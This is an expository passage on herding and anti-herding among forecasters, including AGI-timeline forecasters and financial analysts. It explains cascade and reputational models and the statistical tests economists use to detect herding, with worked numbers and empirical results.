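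Bikhchandani and colleagues call this fragility, and it distinguishes cascades from conformity maintained by social pressure, which usually grows stronger as more people conform. One possible example they give is a New Mexico village where 84 growers could plant a new hybrid corn. It yielded three times as much as the old seed, and the share of growers planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. Two years later the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. The case shows how fast behaviour can reverse, but it doesn't show that the growers had been ignoring their own evidence, since each might have liked the yield and then disliked the taste without being influenced by the neighbours.

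A sudden joint shift may thus happen because forecasters stop copying one another. AGI forecasters might say for years that AGI by 2035 is unrealistic, partly because everyone else says so, even though many of them have private evidence that it isn't. When a laboratory then publishes a striking result, those forecasters feel free to use that evidence, and many change their public position in the same month. Someone who saw only that month would think they had started to copy one another. This is a natural extension of the original model, in which each person decides only once, because AGI forecasters can change their minds.

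Frequent public news also makes it hard for a wrong cascade to last. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when private signals are right 75% of the time and there is no public news, a line of a thousand people ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public signal of the same quality per thousand people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. Forecasters of AGI get public news every few weeks. If they have been wrong together for years, they seem more likely to have all misread the news than to have stayed in a cascade despite it.

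### When forecasters share some of their sources

So far the private signals have been independent, but forecasters who read the same newsletters and talk to the same engineers have correlated signals. Awaya and Krishna (2026), in *Social Learning with Correlated Information*, show that correlation doesn't always make forecasters herd sooner and go wrong more often.

Their model can be described as giving each person a fixed chance of sharing the previous person's source and getting an identical signal. Otherwise, she draws a new signal. Everyone knows this chance, but nobody knows whether a particular person's source was new. A herd always forms eventually, and it is sometimes wrong.

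Awaya and Krishna's main example starts with a 60% probability of yes and signals that are right 70% of the time. The herd is wrong about 22% of the time when sources are independent and 30% of the time when everyone has the same source. Between these two cases, as sharing becomes more likely, the risk of a wrong herd climbs, drops suddenly, and climbs again, infinitely many times. For instance, when the chance of sharing the previous person's source passes one third, the risk falls from about 25% to about 22%.

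The drop occurs because people discount answers that may repeat one another. Below one third, two noes in a row make the next person ignore a yes signal. Above one third, it takes three, because the second no may have come from the same source as the first. The next person therefore still uses her own signal after two noes, which benefits everyone after her.

For the same reason, more similar signals can produce less similar answers before a herd forms. Neighbours in the line disagree more often just above the threshold than just below it, although their signals are slightly more alike. This happens only when a small increase in correlation crosses a threshold.

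For an onlooker, the most important result is that almost any record of answers is consistent with rational behaviour. If ten people say no and the eleventh says yes, she looks like a contrarian, and with independent signals she would have no good reason to say yes. With the numbers in the example, she has a good reason if each person is at least about 89% likely to share the previous person's source, because the ten noes may then be little more evidence than one. Awaya and Krishna prove that any finite sequence of answers can occur if the signals are correlated enough, provided that the first answer goes against what people initially thought more likely. If the first answer agrees with what they thought, everyone after that gives the same answer.

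A list of public forecasts in the order they were made can't by itself show whether anyone ignored their own evidence, even if a few forecasters dissent. But if forecasters almost always share sources with those next to them in the order, a sequence in which every forecast differs from the one before is very unlikely. Someone who knew how much the sources overlapped could therefore still use the order of forecasts as evidence.

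### Copying to protect a reputation

In a cascade, people copy because they want to be right. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) considered managers who instead want to be thought able. They found that under certain circumstances these managers imitate other managers' investments and ignore substantial private information. The result depends on the assumption that able people tend to see the same thing, and so tend to be wrong at the same time.

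A simplified version with two forecasters shows why this matters. Half of all forecasters are able, and nobody knows who they are, not even the forecasters themselves. The able ones all receive the same signal about whether AGI will arrive by 2035, and it is right 80% of the time. The others' signals are no better than a coin toss. An employer hears both forecasters' answers, eventually learns what happened, and judges how likely the second forecaster is to be able. If the employer believes that both reported their signals honestly, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

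| | She agreed with the first forecaster | She disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| She was right | 65% | 53% |
| She was wrong | 46% | 13% |

A wrong forecast hurts a forecaster far more if she was wrong alone. Her employer can suppose that two able forecasters who made the same mistake had the same bad luck, but two who disagreed can't both be able.

If the second forecaster's signal contradicts the first one's answer, she thinks yes and no equally likely. If she reports her signal, she can expect the employer to put the chance that she is able at 33% on average. If she repeats the first answer, she can expect about 56%, so she repeats it. She would do so even if earlier evidence made her think the first answer only 40% likely to be right. She would then be publishing an answer she believes is probably wrong, which is herding in the narrow sense. The employer can work this out too, and so learns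 nothing about her from her agreement.

A war or a sudden chip shortage could likewise make all the able AGI forecasters wrong together. AGI forecasters also have to wait a long time for the outcome. Until then, an employer can judge only by whether the two forecasters agree, and would put the chance that the second is able at 60% if they do and 33% if they don't. In this example, the delay makes copying slightly more attractive.

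Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also called *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this kind of herding doesn't require able people's signals to be correlated, contrary to Scharfstein and Stein's claim. With independent signals, the employer would put the chance that the second forecaster is able at 62% if she was right and 29% if she was wrong, whatever the first forecaster said. She therefore gains nothing by copying when she thinks yes and no equally likely. But she is evenly split only in a special case, which in the example is when the two answers were equally likely at the start. If yes began at 60% and the first forecaster said yes, the second still thinks yes 60% likely after receiving a no signal, so she improves her expected reputation by saying yes.

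The objection is correct, but this case is not very troubling, because an honest forecaster who had to answer yes or no would also say yes if she thought the event 60% likely. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that with independent yes-or-no signals and suitable payoffs, people who care about reputation behave exactly like people in a cascade. Their comment also gives an example where reputational and cascade behavior differ. Some forecasters receive no useful evidence, and a first forecaster with none says yes or no at random. Her yes is then weaker evidence than the second forecaster's own no signal, so the second should say no. If uninformative signals are not too common, the second forecaster says yes anyway to protect her reputation, even though all the signals are independent and the two answers were equally likely at the start. Reputational herding therefore does not require correlated signals,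 although correlation makes it stronger.

Copying also depends on what forecasters know about their own ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen consider the case where some have private reason to think themselves more promising than average. With the numbers used above, a promising forecaster copies the first forecaster if her chance of being able is below about 67% when able people's signals are correlated, or below about 55% when they are independent. Correlation therefore changes her decision only if her chance lies between these figures. A forecaster who is confident enough will contradict the first in either case. Some less promising forecasters then also contradict their predecessors without good reason, to look like the confident ones, a behavior Ottaviani and Sørensen call antiherding.

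*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, which models decision makers in firms, similarly predicts that people with a high reputation herd less, because they trust their own signals more and a bad outcome damages them less. Highly correlated information makes herding more likely in that model too. Among AGI forecasters, we would therefore expect reputational herding to be most likely among newcomers whose standing depends on a few senior people, and least likely among those already famous for their predicted AGI dates.

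Trueman (1994), in *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior*, applied the idea to stock analysts, whose pay depends on how able their clients think they are. The model predicts that analysts will publish forecasts closer to earlier earnings expectations, and to forecasts other analysts have already announced, than their evidence justifies.

These distortions can work in opposite directions after news. Forecasters who stay too close to old expectations revise too little, while those who follow colleagues who have already revised may go further than they otherwise would. If the first distortion is stronger, a group of reputation-conscious AGI forecasters would hardly change their forecasts when a striking result came out, then revise them over several months as each saw others do so. But forecasters who were slow to read the result would produce the same pattern.

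### Rewards for standing apart

Reputation can also reward disagreement. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that AGI has a 15% chance of arriving in 2033, a 42.5% chance of arriving earlier and a 42.5% chance of arriving later. Whoever names the closest year wins a prize, and ties split it. If all ten say 2033, each can expect a tenth of the prize. If one of them says 2034 instead, she wins the whole prize if AGI arrives in 2034 or later, which she thinks has a 42.5% chance of happening. She chooses 2034 because nobody else has, even though she has no evidence for it and doesn't think it's the best estimate.

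The others can make the same calculation, so the forecasts spread out. For simplicity, suppose the prize is shared only among those who name the exact year, and a hundred forecasters agree that the probability is 30% for 2033, 20% each for 2032 and 2034, and 15% each for 2031 and 2035. If thirty of them say 2033, twenty each say 2032 and 2034, and fifteen each say 2031 and 2035, everyone expects a hundredth of the prize and nobody can gain by switching. To an onlooker, the forecasters would seem to disagree, even though they all hold the same beliefs.

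If forecasters also have private evidence, a contest gives them a reason to exaggerate it. Their rivals have also seen the public evidence and will forecast dates close to the one it suggests. A forecaster whose private analysis points to a later date has less competition there, so she can improve her chances of winning by forecasting an even later date than her evidence supports.

The exaggeration may even help someone who reads only the average. In the earlier example, the three forecasters with private dates of 2040, 2050 and 2060 gave the demonstration half the weight, and their mean was nearly four years earlier than all the evidence together justified. If a contest had led each of them to give it only a quarter of the weight, they would have said 2038.75, 2046.25 and 2053.75. Their mean would then have matched that evidence exactly, but the individual forecasts would have been less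 accurate on average. Da and Huang found the reverse on Estimize, where seeing other people's forecasts improved individual forecasts and worsened the consensus.

A smaller prize for originality can delay herding but doesn't prevent it. In a version of Banerjee's model, the first person to find the right option earns more than those who choose it later, roughly as in academic research. People with private signals then follow them until the number of others who have chosen any one option exceeds a threshold. If the first person's reward is only slightly larger, the threshold is one, as it is with equal rewards. It rises as the later rewards shrink towards zero.

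It isn't obvious which incentive is stronger for AGI forecasters. A commentator who depends on attention gains from publishing an unusual date, while a junior researcher may gain more by agreeing with the people who will decide on her next job. If a group contains both kinds of people, their distortions could cancel out, leaving the spread of dates about right even though hardly anyone published an honest estimate.

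### What each explanation predicts

Dispersion and the use of private evidence best distinguish these explanations, but an observer can't judge whether forecasts are too close together or too far apart without knowing what private evidence the forecasters had. The cascade row applies when forecasters publicly choose among only a few positions, and the anti-herding row applies to contests of the kind just described.

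| | Mean | Dispersion | Order of moves | Use of private evidence | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared news | Moves towards the date the news suggests | Usually falls, but can rise if people read the news differently | Need not matter, though slow readers move later | Everyone still uses it | Alike, because everyone missed the same things |
| Cascade | The first few people fix the majority view, and it stays until public news breaks it | Almost none once the cascade starts | Crucial, because later people follow earlier ones | Later people ignore it | Nearly everyone is right or wrong together |
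| Reputational herding | Stays near old expectations or moves towards early and prominent forecasters | Too small for the private evidence people have | Later forecasters shade towards earlier ones, newcomers more than famous people | People have it but leave some of it out of what they publish | Alike, and on average larger than those of the forecasters' honest estimates |
| Anti-herding | Changes little if exaggerations cancel out, and may become more accurate | Too large | Later forecasters avoid crowded dates, but people can also do this by guessing what others will say | People exaggerate it | Larger for individuals, but they partly cancel out in the mean |

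## Can forecast errors show herding when everyone was hit by the same surprise?

One unforeseen event can make all forecasters equally wrong, so the direction of their errors is better evidence of herding than the size. A forecaster who herds publishes a forecast between her own best estimate and the consensus, so the outcome tends to fall on the side of her forecast away from the consensus.

Suppose the consensus forecast for a company's earnings is $2.00 a share. Lena, an analyst, believes earnings follow a normal distribution centered on $2.20, with a standard deviation of 20 cents. If she publishes $2.20, her forecast has a 50% chance of being too high. That chance falls to 31% if she moves her forecast toward the consensus, to $2.10, and rises to 69% if she moves it further away, to $2.30.

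Lena might shade her forecast toward the consensus even if she doesn't care about agreeing with anyone. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, describe clients who judge a forecaster by how good her private information seems. Suppose Lena's $2.20 is the midpoint between the $2.00 everyone already expected and a private signal of $2.40. A client who assumes her forecast is honest will infer the $2.40, and will think less of her if earnings come out near $2.20, as she expects. If she publishes $2.10 instead, the client will infer a signal of $2.20, which matches the earnings she expects. But clients who understand this incentive stop assuming her forecast is honest, and in the model she can then convince them only that her signal was high or low, not by how much. Contests reward exaggeration instead, so forecasters who face both incentives are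 honest only if the two balance exactly.

### Counting the misses

A single forecast reveals very little, since even Lena's honest forecast will be too high half the time. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, developed a test that uses many forecasts. Write F for a forecast, C for the lagged consensus, and A for the actual result. The researcher first takes the forecasts above the consensus and finds the share that exceeded the result. She then takes the forecasts below the consensus and finds the share that fell short of it. The statistic S is the average of the two:

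S = ½ [P(F > A | F > C) + P(F < A | F < C)].

The vertical bar means "given that", and the calculation excludes forecasts that match the result exactly. If analysts publish their honest best estimates, both chances and S equal one half. Herding lowers S, and anti-herding raises it.

Suppose 120 forecasts are above the consensus and 48 exceed the result, while 80 are below the consensus and 32 fall below the result. Both shares are 0.4, so S is 0.4, which suggests herding.

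### Why a shared surprise cancels

Suppose an unexpected boom lifts profits across many companies, and results beat 70% of all forecasts. If nobody herded, results should beat about 70% of the forecasts above the consensus and 70% of those below it. A forecast above the consensus then has a 0.3 chance of exceeding the result, and one below the consensus has a 0.7 chance of falling short of it, so S is still 0.5.

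If analysts herded, the forecasts above the consensus were too low even before the boom, and those below it were too high. The two chances might then be 0.2 and 0.6, and S would be 0.4.

The cancellation works because S gives the two groups equal weight, whatever their sizes. *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information* (Chen and Jiang, 2005) uses a simpler statistic, the share of all forecasts that are either above both the consensus and the result or below both. With 120 honest forecasts above the consensus, 80 below it and the same boom, that share would be 92 out of 200, or 46%, which looks like mild herding.

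The difference can be large. In *Do German security analysts herd?*, Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues (2008) calculated S for earnings forecasts of German companies. In 1998, about 83% of forecasts were too high. The two chances were 0.860 and 0.185, so S was 0.523. These figures imply that only about a quarter of that year's forecasts were above the consensus, so the simpler statistic would have been below 0.4 and would have suggested strong herding.

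A big surprise can still hide herding, because its effects on S cancel out only when nobody herds. With normally distributed errors, shading that produces an S of 0.40 in an ordinary year produces about 0.41 when results beat 70% of honest forecasts, and about 0.47 when they beat 95%. If results beat every forecast, the two chances are 0 and 1, so S is 0.5 whatever the analysts did. A big surprise hides anti-herding in the same way, which may partly explain why 1998 had the lowest S of the twelve years in the German data.

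### What the test can and can't withstand

Bernhardt and colleagues say their test is also robust to systematic optimism or pessimism, and to differences between the earnings analysts forecast and the earnings the researcher observes. Both affect the test much as a shared surprise does. If analysts ignore a one-off charge that the database includes, nearly all their forecasts will look too high, which raises one of the test's two probabilities and lowers the other.

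They also list correlated information among analysts. Lena's best estimate already reflects whatever she can see of what her colleagues know, so it is equally likely to be too high or too low even if they all read the same accounts. New information that arrives while analysts are still publishing doesn't change this. Those who forecast later know more and make smaller errors, but an honest forecast is still as likely to be too high as too low.

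However, the test can't detect some kinds of copying. An analyst who republishes the consensus exactly is neither above nor below it, so her forecast drops out of the calculation. And if a whole profession became optimistic by following one admired analyst, that optimism would cancel out just as it would if each analyst had become optimistic independently. S measures how analysts treat their differences from the consensus, not how the consensus formed.

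Naujoks and colleagues mention two other weaknesses. If companies steer their reported earnings towards the consensus forecast, forecasts above it will tend to be too high and those below too low, so honest analysts will seem to anti-herd. Analysts may also forecast naively, starting from the last reported earnings and adjusting too little, which can look like herding. Naujoks and colleagues checked for this and found that, over the whole sample, forecasts tracked the coming result more closely than the last one. Clements points out that noise can also mimic anti-herding in tests of this kind.

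### What analysts' forecasts showed

Bernhardt and colleagues concluded that American analysts anti-herd, with forecasts that systematically overshot the consensus in the direction of the analysts' private information. Naujoks and colleagues describe the data as quarterly earnings forecasts for 4,456 companies from 1989 to 2001, with an average of ten analysts per company in each quarter.

The German results were similar. Across 77,279 forecasts of annual earnings from 1994 to 2005, a forecast above the consensus exceeded actual earnings 61.7% of the time, and one below it fell short of them 54.9% of the time, so S was 0.583. S was above one half in every year. Naujoks and colleagues take this to mean that analysts biased their forecasts away from the consensus 58.3% of the time, but S doesn't measure how many forecasts are biased. The same value could arise if every analyst exaggerated a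 little, or if some exaggerated a lot and the rest not at all.

They also looked separately at companies on the Neuer Markt, the German exchange segment for young technology firms, during the internet bubble. The test showed significant anti-herding there too, although many people thought that analysts had followed one another in those years. Once a consensus existed, analysts seem to have exaggerated their disagreements with it. The test can't show whether their enthusiasm was sensible or whether each had arrived at it alone, because shared optimism cancels out in it.

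German analysts anti-herded more when many others followed the same company. S was 0.564 for the companies with the fewest analysts and 0.610 for those with the most. Bernhardt and colleagues found the opposite in America, so the idea that analysts exaggerate more to stand out in a larger group fits only the German results.

### Measuring the exaggeration

In 2001 the economist Eric Zitzewitz published a way to measure how much analysts exaggerate. Suppose Lena's private evidence justifies a forecast 10 cents above the consensus, but she publishes one 24 cents above it. She has exaggerated her difference from the consensus by a factor of 2.4. A researcher can't see her evidence, but can estimate the average factor from many forecasts and results with the regression

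A − C = a + b(F − C) + error.

Suppose a forecast is 10 cents above the consensus. If forecasts are honest, the result is on average also 10 cents above the consensus, so b is 1. If analysts exaggerate by a factor of 2.4, the result is on average only about 4 cents above the consensus, so b is 1/2.4, or about 0.42. If analysts herd, b is greater than 1.

Chen and Jiang derive an equivalent regression from the weights analysts give their evidence. Let y be an analyst's private signal, h the correct weight for it, and k the weight she gives it. Her best estimate is C + h(y − C), but she publishes C + k(y − C). The exaggeration factor is k/h, and b is its inverse, h/k.

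Subtracting the consensus from both the result and the forecast removes the information everyone already had. A later surprise that raises all companies' earnings by the same amount increases the intercept a but does not change the slope b. News that arrives after the consensus forms but before an analyst publishes is a bigger problem, because it moves her forecast away from the old consensus for a public reason, while the regression treats the whole difference as private information. To check whether this mattered, Chen and Jiang replaced the consensus with a prediction based on up-to-date public information and got similar results.

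Zitzewitz found that American analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus by an average factor of about 2.4. If Lena is typical and publishes $2.24 when the consensus is $2.00, a reader should expect about $2.10, discounting more than half of her difference from the consensus. Zitzewitz also found that the later forecasts of the best 10% of analysts contained roughly six times as much new information as those of the worst 40%.

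An exaggeration factor of 2.4 is compatible with an S of only 0.583. If private information and errors are normally distributed, a factor of 2.4 gives an S of about 0.58 when private information explains 3.5% of the variance in how far results are from the consensus. If it explains half of the variance, the same factor gives an S of 0.80. Analysts with little private information can therefore exaggerate a lot without moving S far from one half.

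Herding is even harder to detect among such analysts. In the first case, an analyst who moves her forecast nearly all the way to the consensus still has an S of about 0.44, so a researcher who expects copiers to have an S near zero would not identify her as herding.

Chen and Jiang applied both the regression and their simpler statistic to 1,367,599 quarterly forecasts by 5,306 American analysts from 1985 to 2001. On average, the analysts gave their private information too much weight. They did this more when their forecasts were more favourable than the consensus than when they were less favourable, and in the less favourable cases they sometimes gave it too little weight. An average factor can therefore hide a tendency to exaggerate good news and play down bad news.

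Chen and Jiang thought incentives explained more of this than overconfidence did. Less able analysts exaggerated more, and analysts exaggerated more about heavily traded stocks, where a striking forecast could bring their employers more commission. But neither the regression nor S depends on the motive, because an analyst who sincerely overrates her own research produces the same errors as one who exaggerates to attract clients.

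They also showed why a researcher can't identify herders by how close their forecasts are to the consensus. Suppose one analyst's private signal deserves a weight of 10% and she gives it 20%, while another's deserves 80% and he gives it 60%. She exaggerates her signal and he herds, but her forecasts are on average slightly closer to the consensus than his because she has so little private information to exaggerate.

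### What both tests need

The tests need many outcomes because each one is partly luck. If forecasts are evenly split above and below the consensus and their errors are independent, the standard error of S is about 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of forecasts. With about 100 independent forecasts, an S of 0.4 is two standard errors below 0.5. For an S of 0.45 to be that far below, there must be about 400.

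Forecasts of the same result aren't independent, so the number of forecasts can overstate the evidence. The 77,279 German forecasts covered only about 1,800 annual results. But even if each result counted as a single observation, an S of 0.583 would be more than six standard errors above one half.

Allayioti and Garratt had less data on each forecaster when they applied the tests to exchange-rate forecasts. They included anyone who had made at least ten forecasts for a given currency and horizon. With ten independent forecasts, the standard error of S is about 0.16, so an honest forecaster could easily have an S of 0.35 or 0.65. About 77% of forecasters had an S above one half, which is more informative than any one forecaster's S. But people who forecast the same currency in the same months face the same outcomes, so their results aren't independent.

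In Allayioti and Garratt's regressions of forecast errors, about half of the cases showed neither herding nor anti-herding. They report anti-herding in 31% of cases and herding in 18%, but their results for individual currencies average about 50% anti-herding and 2% herding. Anti-herding was more common in both sets of figures.

The tests also need a consensus that the forecaster could have seen. Naujoks and colleagues built a separate consensus for each forecast, using the other analysts' latest forecasts from the previous 90 days. They left out forecasts published on the same day, because the analyst probably hadn't had time to use them. They started their sample in 1994, because the database often recorded earlier forecasts late.

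Comparing a forecast with a consensus from the wrong date can create false evidence of anti-herding. Suppose Lena honestly forecasts $2.20 in January, and good news in February leads her colleagues to forecast $2.50. Her forecast is below the February consensus and will probably also fall short of the result, because she hadn't seen the good news. A researcher who compares her forecast with that consensus could wrongly conclude that she exaggerated her pessimism.

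Finally, the researcher must know whether people are forecasting medians or means. S suits medians, which are equally likely to be too high or too low, while the regression suits means, which are right on average. The mean and median are close for quantities with a roughly symmetric distribution, such as earnings in a normal year. They can be far apart for AGI dates, because a small chance of a very late arrival moves the mean later while hardly changing the median.

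If everyone publishes means, S can still work, because the resulting tendency to be too late cancels out, as shared pessimism does. It doesn't cancel if forecasters on one side of the consensus publish means and those on the other publish medians. Suppose those who expect AGI later than the consensus publish means, which turn out too late 60% of the time, while those who expect it earlier publish medians, which turn out too early half the time. S would be 0.55, and honest forecasters would seem to anti-herd. Someone who publishes the earliest plausible date is giving neither a mean nor a median, so her errors can't show whether she herds.

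### Why one outcome is not enough

The boom didn't spoil the test because it affected many companies, each with its own consensus and result. But if a thousand people forecast one event, their errors are all measured against the same outcome.

Suppose five people forecast AGI in 2029, 2031, 2033, 2036 and 2048, after seeing a consensus of 2034. If AGI arrives in 2035, both forecasts above the consensus are too late and all three below it are too early. Both chances are 1, so S is 1. If it arrives in 2040, only one of the two later forecasts is too late, so S is 0.75. If it arrives in 2060, all five are too early, so S is 0.5.

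With one outcome and one consensus, S can't fall below one half. If the outcome is later than the consensus, every forecast earlier than the consensus is also earlier than the outcome, so one of the two chances is 1. The same is true in reverse if the outcome is earlier. Even if all five forecasters had shaded their dates heavily towards 2034, S would still show no herding, and adding another thousand forecasters wouldn't change that.

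The regression also fails, because the difference between the outcome and the consensus is the same for all five forecasters. The slope b is therefore zero whatever they forecast, which implies infinite exaggeration even if everyone herded. These distortions disappear with many outcomes, because more of the honest forecasts tend to be above the consensus when the outcome is above it, and below when the outcome is below.

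Repeating the survey over several years gives different consensuses, so S can fall below 0.5, but every forecast is still compared with the same outcome. If AGI arrives later than anyone forecast in any of those years, the two chances are 0 and 1 throughout and S is 0.5. A hundred people who published a date every month for ten years would produce 12,000 forecasts, but a researcher would have only one arrival date to compare them with, and for AGI that date isn't known yet.

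## Why do tests on forecast revisions report herding where there is none?

Tests based on forecast errors have to wait for outcomes. Economists who don't want to wait can study revisions instead. If forecasters copy one another, those above the consensus should come down and those below it should go up, so researchers estimate the regression

revision = a + c(earlier forecast − consensus) + error.

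If the slope c is −0.5, a forecaster who was ten years above the consensus has moved five years further down than one who was at the consensus. Researchers usually take a negative slope as a sign of herding and a positive one as a sign of anti-herding.

By this test, the forecasters at 2040, 2050 and 2060 herded, although none of them saw the others' dates. After the demonstration that suggested 2035, their revisions were −2.5, −7.5 and −12.5 years. They had been ten years below their mean, at it and ten years above it, so the slope of revision against distance from the mean is −0.5. Each revision is w(s − mᵢ), where mᵢ is the forecaster's previous date, so the slope is always −w, minus the weight they gave the news. It would still be −0.5 if the demonstration had suggested 2070 and all three had moved later.

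The slope would also be −0.5 if there had been no news and each forecaster had moved halfway to the group mean. Using an older consensus doesn't help, because subtracting the same new number from all three dates leaves the slope unchanged.

The test can also miss a joint movement. The five forecasters who moved from 2031, 2034, 2036, 2041 and 2050 to 2029, 2031, 2033, 2036 and 2048 have a slope of almost zero. They all moved earlier, but the later dates didn't systematically move further than the earlier ones. The slope would be the same even if they had all been following a famous forecaster.

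The test makes more sense for one person's forecasts of many events. Suppose the last published consensus for next year's inflation was 2.0%, and Ravi's research leads him to forecast 2.4%. If that is his honest best estimate, later news should not change it on average, because he would already have allowed for any change he could foresee. Over many quarters, his revisions should be unrelated to how far his forecast was from the last consensus. This holds only if Ravi gave his research the right weight and the test uses a consensus he had seen.

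### An early test on growth forecasts

In *Copycats and Common Swings*, Gallo, Granger and Jeon (2002) studied monthly forecasts of economic growth in the United States, Britain and Japan. For each year from 1993 to 1996, a forecaster could submit 24 forecasts, from January of the previous year to December of the year itself. They regressed each forecast on the forecaster's own forecast, the group's mean and the group's standard deviation, all from a month earlier.

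In the United States, a rise of one percentage point in the previous month's mean forecast went with a rise of only 0.04 points in the typical forecaster's new forecast, compared with 0.85 points for the same rise in the forecaster's own previous forecast. British forecasters varied more, and 19 of the 31 in the sample gave the group mean a significantly positive weight, with estimates as high as 0.61. Two of the ten Japanese forecasters seemed to follow the group and ignore their own previous forecasts.

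If a company forecasts high growth and keeps that forecast while others gradually raise theirs, it ends up closer to the mean without having imitated anyone. Gallo and colleagues therefore counted a shrinking distance from the mean as imitation only if the company also gave the group mean a significant weight.

They suspected that forecasters paid too much attention to one another and too little to the economy, and warned that a group could converge on the wrong figure. In December 1995, the American forecasters expected growth of 2.6% to 3.4% for that year, but the first official estimate was 2.1%. However, a shared surprise or a change in how statisticians measured growth could also have caused this error.

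A positive weight on the group mean isn't enough to show herding either. Forecasters saw each month's mean only after submitting their own forecasts, so they learned something new from it about what others knew. A forecaster who used it sensibly would also give it a positive weight. The regression also included no measure of economic news. Gallo and colleagues noticed that the mean often jumped in January, probably because of new figures for the previous year, and acknowledged that new information is difficult to separate from imitation in a revised forecast.

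### Why noise looks like both herding and anti-herding

Clements asked what such tests would find if forecasters paid no attention to one another at all. In his model, the quantity they forecast, such as inflation, follows

yₜ = φyₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

where φ measures how much of last quarter's value carries over and uₜ is a new shock with variance Q. Each forecaster knows last quarter's value and has a private signal of the coming one, equal to yₜ plus a private error. The correct weight h for that signal is Q divided by the sum of Q and the variance of the private error. The forecaster uses exactly this weight but then adds noise with variance V, which is new each time. When forecasting two quarters ahead, she multiplies her forecast for the next quarter by φ and again adds noise. The group is large enough for private errors and noise to cancel out in the consensus.

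Clements applied three tests to these imaginary forecasters. The weights test, adapted from Gallo and colleagues, regresses a new forecast on the forecaster's previous forecast of the same event and the lagged consensus. It suggests herding if the consensus has a nonzero weight and the two weights add up to less than one. The revision test is the regression at the start of this section. The error test, adapted from Bernhardt and colleagues, replaces the revision with the forecast error. A negative slope, which suggests herding in the revision test, suggests anti-herding in the error test, because forecasts above the consensus then tend to turn out too high.

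With the lagged consensus, the slopes are

revision test: −V / (φ²Q[h + φ²(1 − h)²] + V)

error test: −V / (Q[h + φ²(1 − h)²] + V).

In both formulas, the denominator is the variance of the forecaster's distance from the lagged consensus, so each slope is the negative of the share of that variance that comes from noise. Both slopes are zero without noise, however much private information forecasters have, and approach −1 as noise grows.

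No forecaster in the model herds or anti-herds. Yet when φ is 0.8, Q is 1, and h and V are both 0.5, the slope is −0.54 in the revision test, which suggests strong herding, and −0.43 in the error test, which suggests strong anti-herding.

The same noise can have both effects. Suppose the consensus forecast for inflation is 2.0%, Ravi has no good reason to disagree, and a mistake in his spreadsheet leads him to publish 2.3%. He doesn't repeat the mistake next quarter, so his forecast falls back towards 2.0% and he seems to have joined the herd. Inflation also tends to come out nearer 2.0% than 2.3%, so his original forecast seems to have exaggerated his disagreement.

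Noise affects the weights test differently. With the same numbers, a forecaster who never looks at the consensus would seem to give it a weight of 0.62 and her own previous forecast only 0.45, because her previous forecast is a noisy record of what she knew, while the consensus is a cleaner record of older information. Clements gives the sum of the two weights as exactly one in this case. Here it is about 1.07, whereas a sum below one would suggest herding.

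Spreadsheet mistakes are one source of noise in this sense, but Clements shows that it can also arise when forecasters overrate their private signals, hold fixed views about the long run, use different models, or dislike some errors more than others. For example, an AGI forecaster who thinks it much worse to be caught unprepared than to prepare too soon might deliberately publish a date earlier than she expects. She isn't reacting to anyone else, but the tests treat the difference as noise.

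### What the tests found in American forecasts

Clements then applied the tests to about 150 people in the Survey of Professional Forecasters who had each made at least ten forecasts at a given horizon. The ranges in the table cover different horizons.

| Test | Result counted | Inflation | Output growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights test | Consensus has a nonzero weight | 24–31% of forecasters | 20–29% |
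| Weights test | Full herding pattern | 5–8% | 1–4% |
| Revision test | Herding | 57–67% | 34–59% |
| Error test | Anti-herding | 58–66% | 30–58% |

The revision test suggests that most inflation forecasters herd, but the error test suggests that most of them do the opposite. Requiring at least thirty forecasts from each person didn't change the pattern. Clements concluded that the evidence for herding or anti-herding was far from compelling, and that the forecasters differed mainly because of noise or because they never saw the underlying economy clearly.

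The contradiction supports that reading, because noise would produce it. The low figures for the full herding pattern are weaker evidence, because that test can miss obvious copying. Suppose a forecaster always publishes the average of her own previous forecast and the lagged consensus. Each gets a weight of 0.5, so the weights add up to exactly one and the test doesn't flag her. Clements showed only that the popular tests can't establish herding, so some forecasters may still herd.

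His results also cast doubt on earlier studies. Clements lists twenty papers on herding in macroeconomic and business forecasts. Six of the eight published before 2010 reported some form of herding, while eight of the twelve published from 2010 onwards reported anti-herding. Forecasters' behaviour may have changed, but so did the tests economists used. Several of the later papers used the approach of Bernhardt and colleagues, in which noise biases the results towards anti-herding.

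### Which consensus had the forecasters seen?

So far the tests have used a lagged consensus, one that forecasters could have seen before making the earlier of the two forecasts. Using the current consensus, the average of everyone's forecasts in the same survey, would be a problem because forecasters don't yet know the others' answers when they fill in the questionnaire.

Suppose Ravi forecasts 2.4% when the last published consensus is 2.0%. Everyone else has also done some research, and the new average is 2.2%. That average is probably better than Ravi's forecast, because forecasters' individual errors largely cancel out. The gap of 0.2 points is mostly his own error, and later data will tend to remove it. Ravi's next forecast will probably be closer to 2.2%, even if he never sees the survey.

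In Clements's model, everyone soon learns the value the old private signals were about, so the gap disappears completely. The revision test then has a slope of exactly −1, with or without noise. The error test also gives −1 if the researcher uses the average of forecasts made at the same time. Both tests therefore give their strongest possible result, in opposite directions, even though the forecasters use their information perfectly and ignore one another.

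In the American data, using the current consensus raised the share of inflation forecasters who seemed to herd from 57–67% to 74–79%. For output growth, the share rose to 62–74%.

Using the lagged consensus prevents many false alarms, but it can also hide real copying. Professional forecasters talk to clients and read one another's reports, so they may have a good idea of the current consensus before anyone publishes it. A forecaster who copies the new average after reading it is also reacting to a figure that the lagged test leaves out.

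### Nine currencies

Allayioti and Garratt, in a European Central Bank working paper, show how much this choice can matter. They used monthly forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar, going back about thirty years for some. Typically 40 to 50 people forecast each of the main currencies at any one time.

The forecasts looked one, three, six or twelve months ahead, so the researchers had to match forecasts for the same date. For example, a three-month forecast made in January and a one-month forecast made in March both concern April, and the difference between them is the revision. In this example, the current consensus is the average of the three-month forecasts made in January, and the lagged consensus is the average of the six-month forecasts for April made the previous October.

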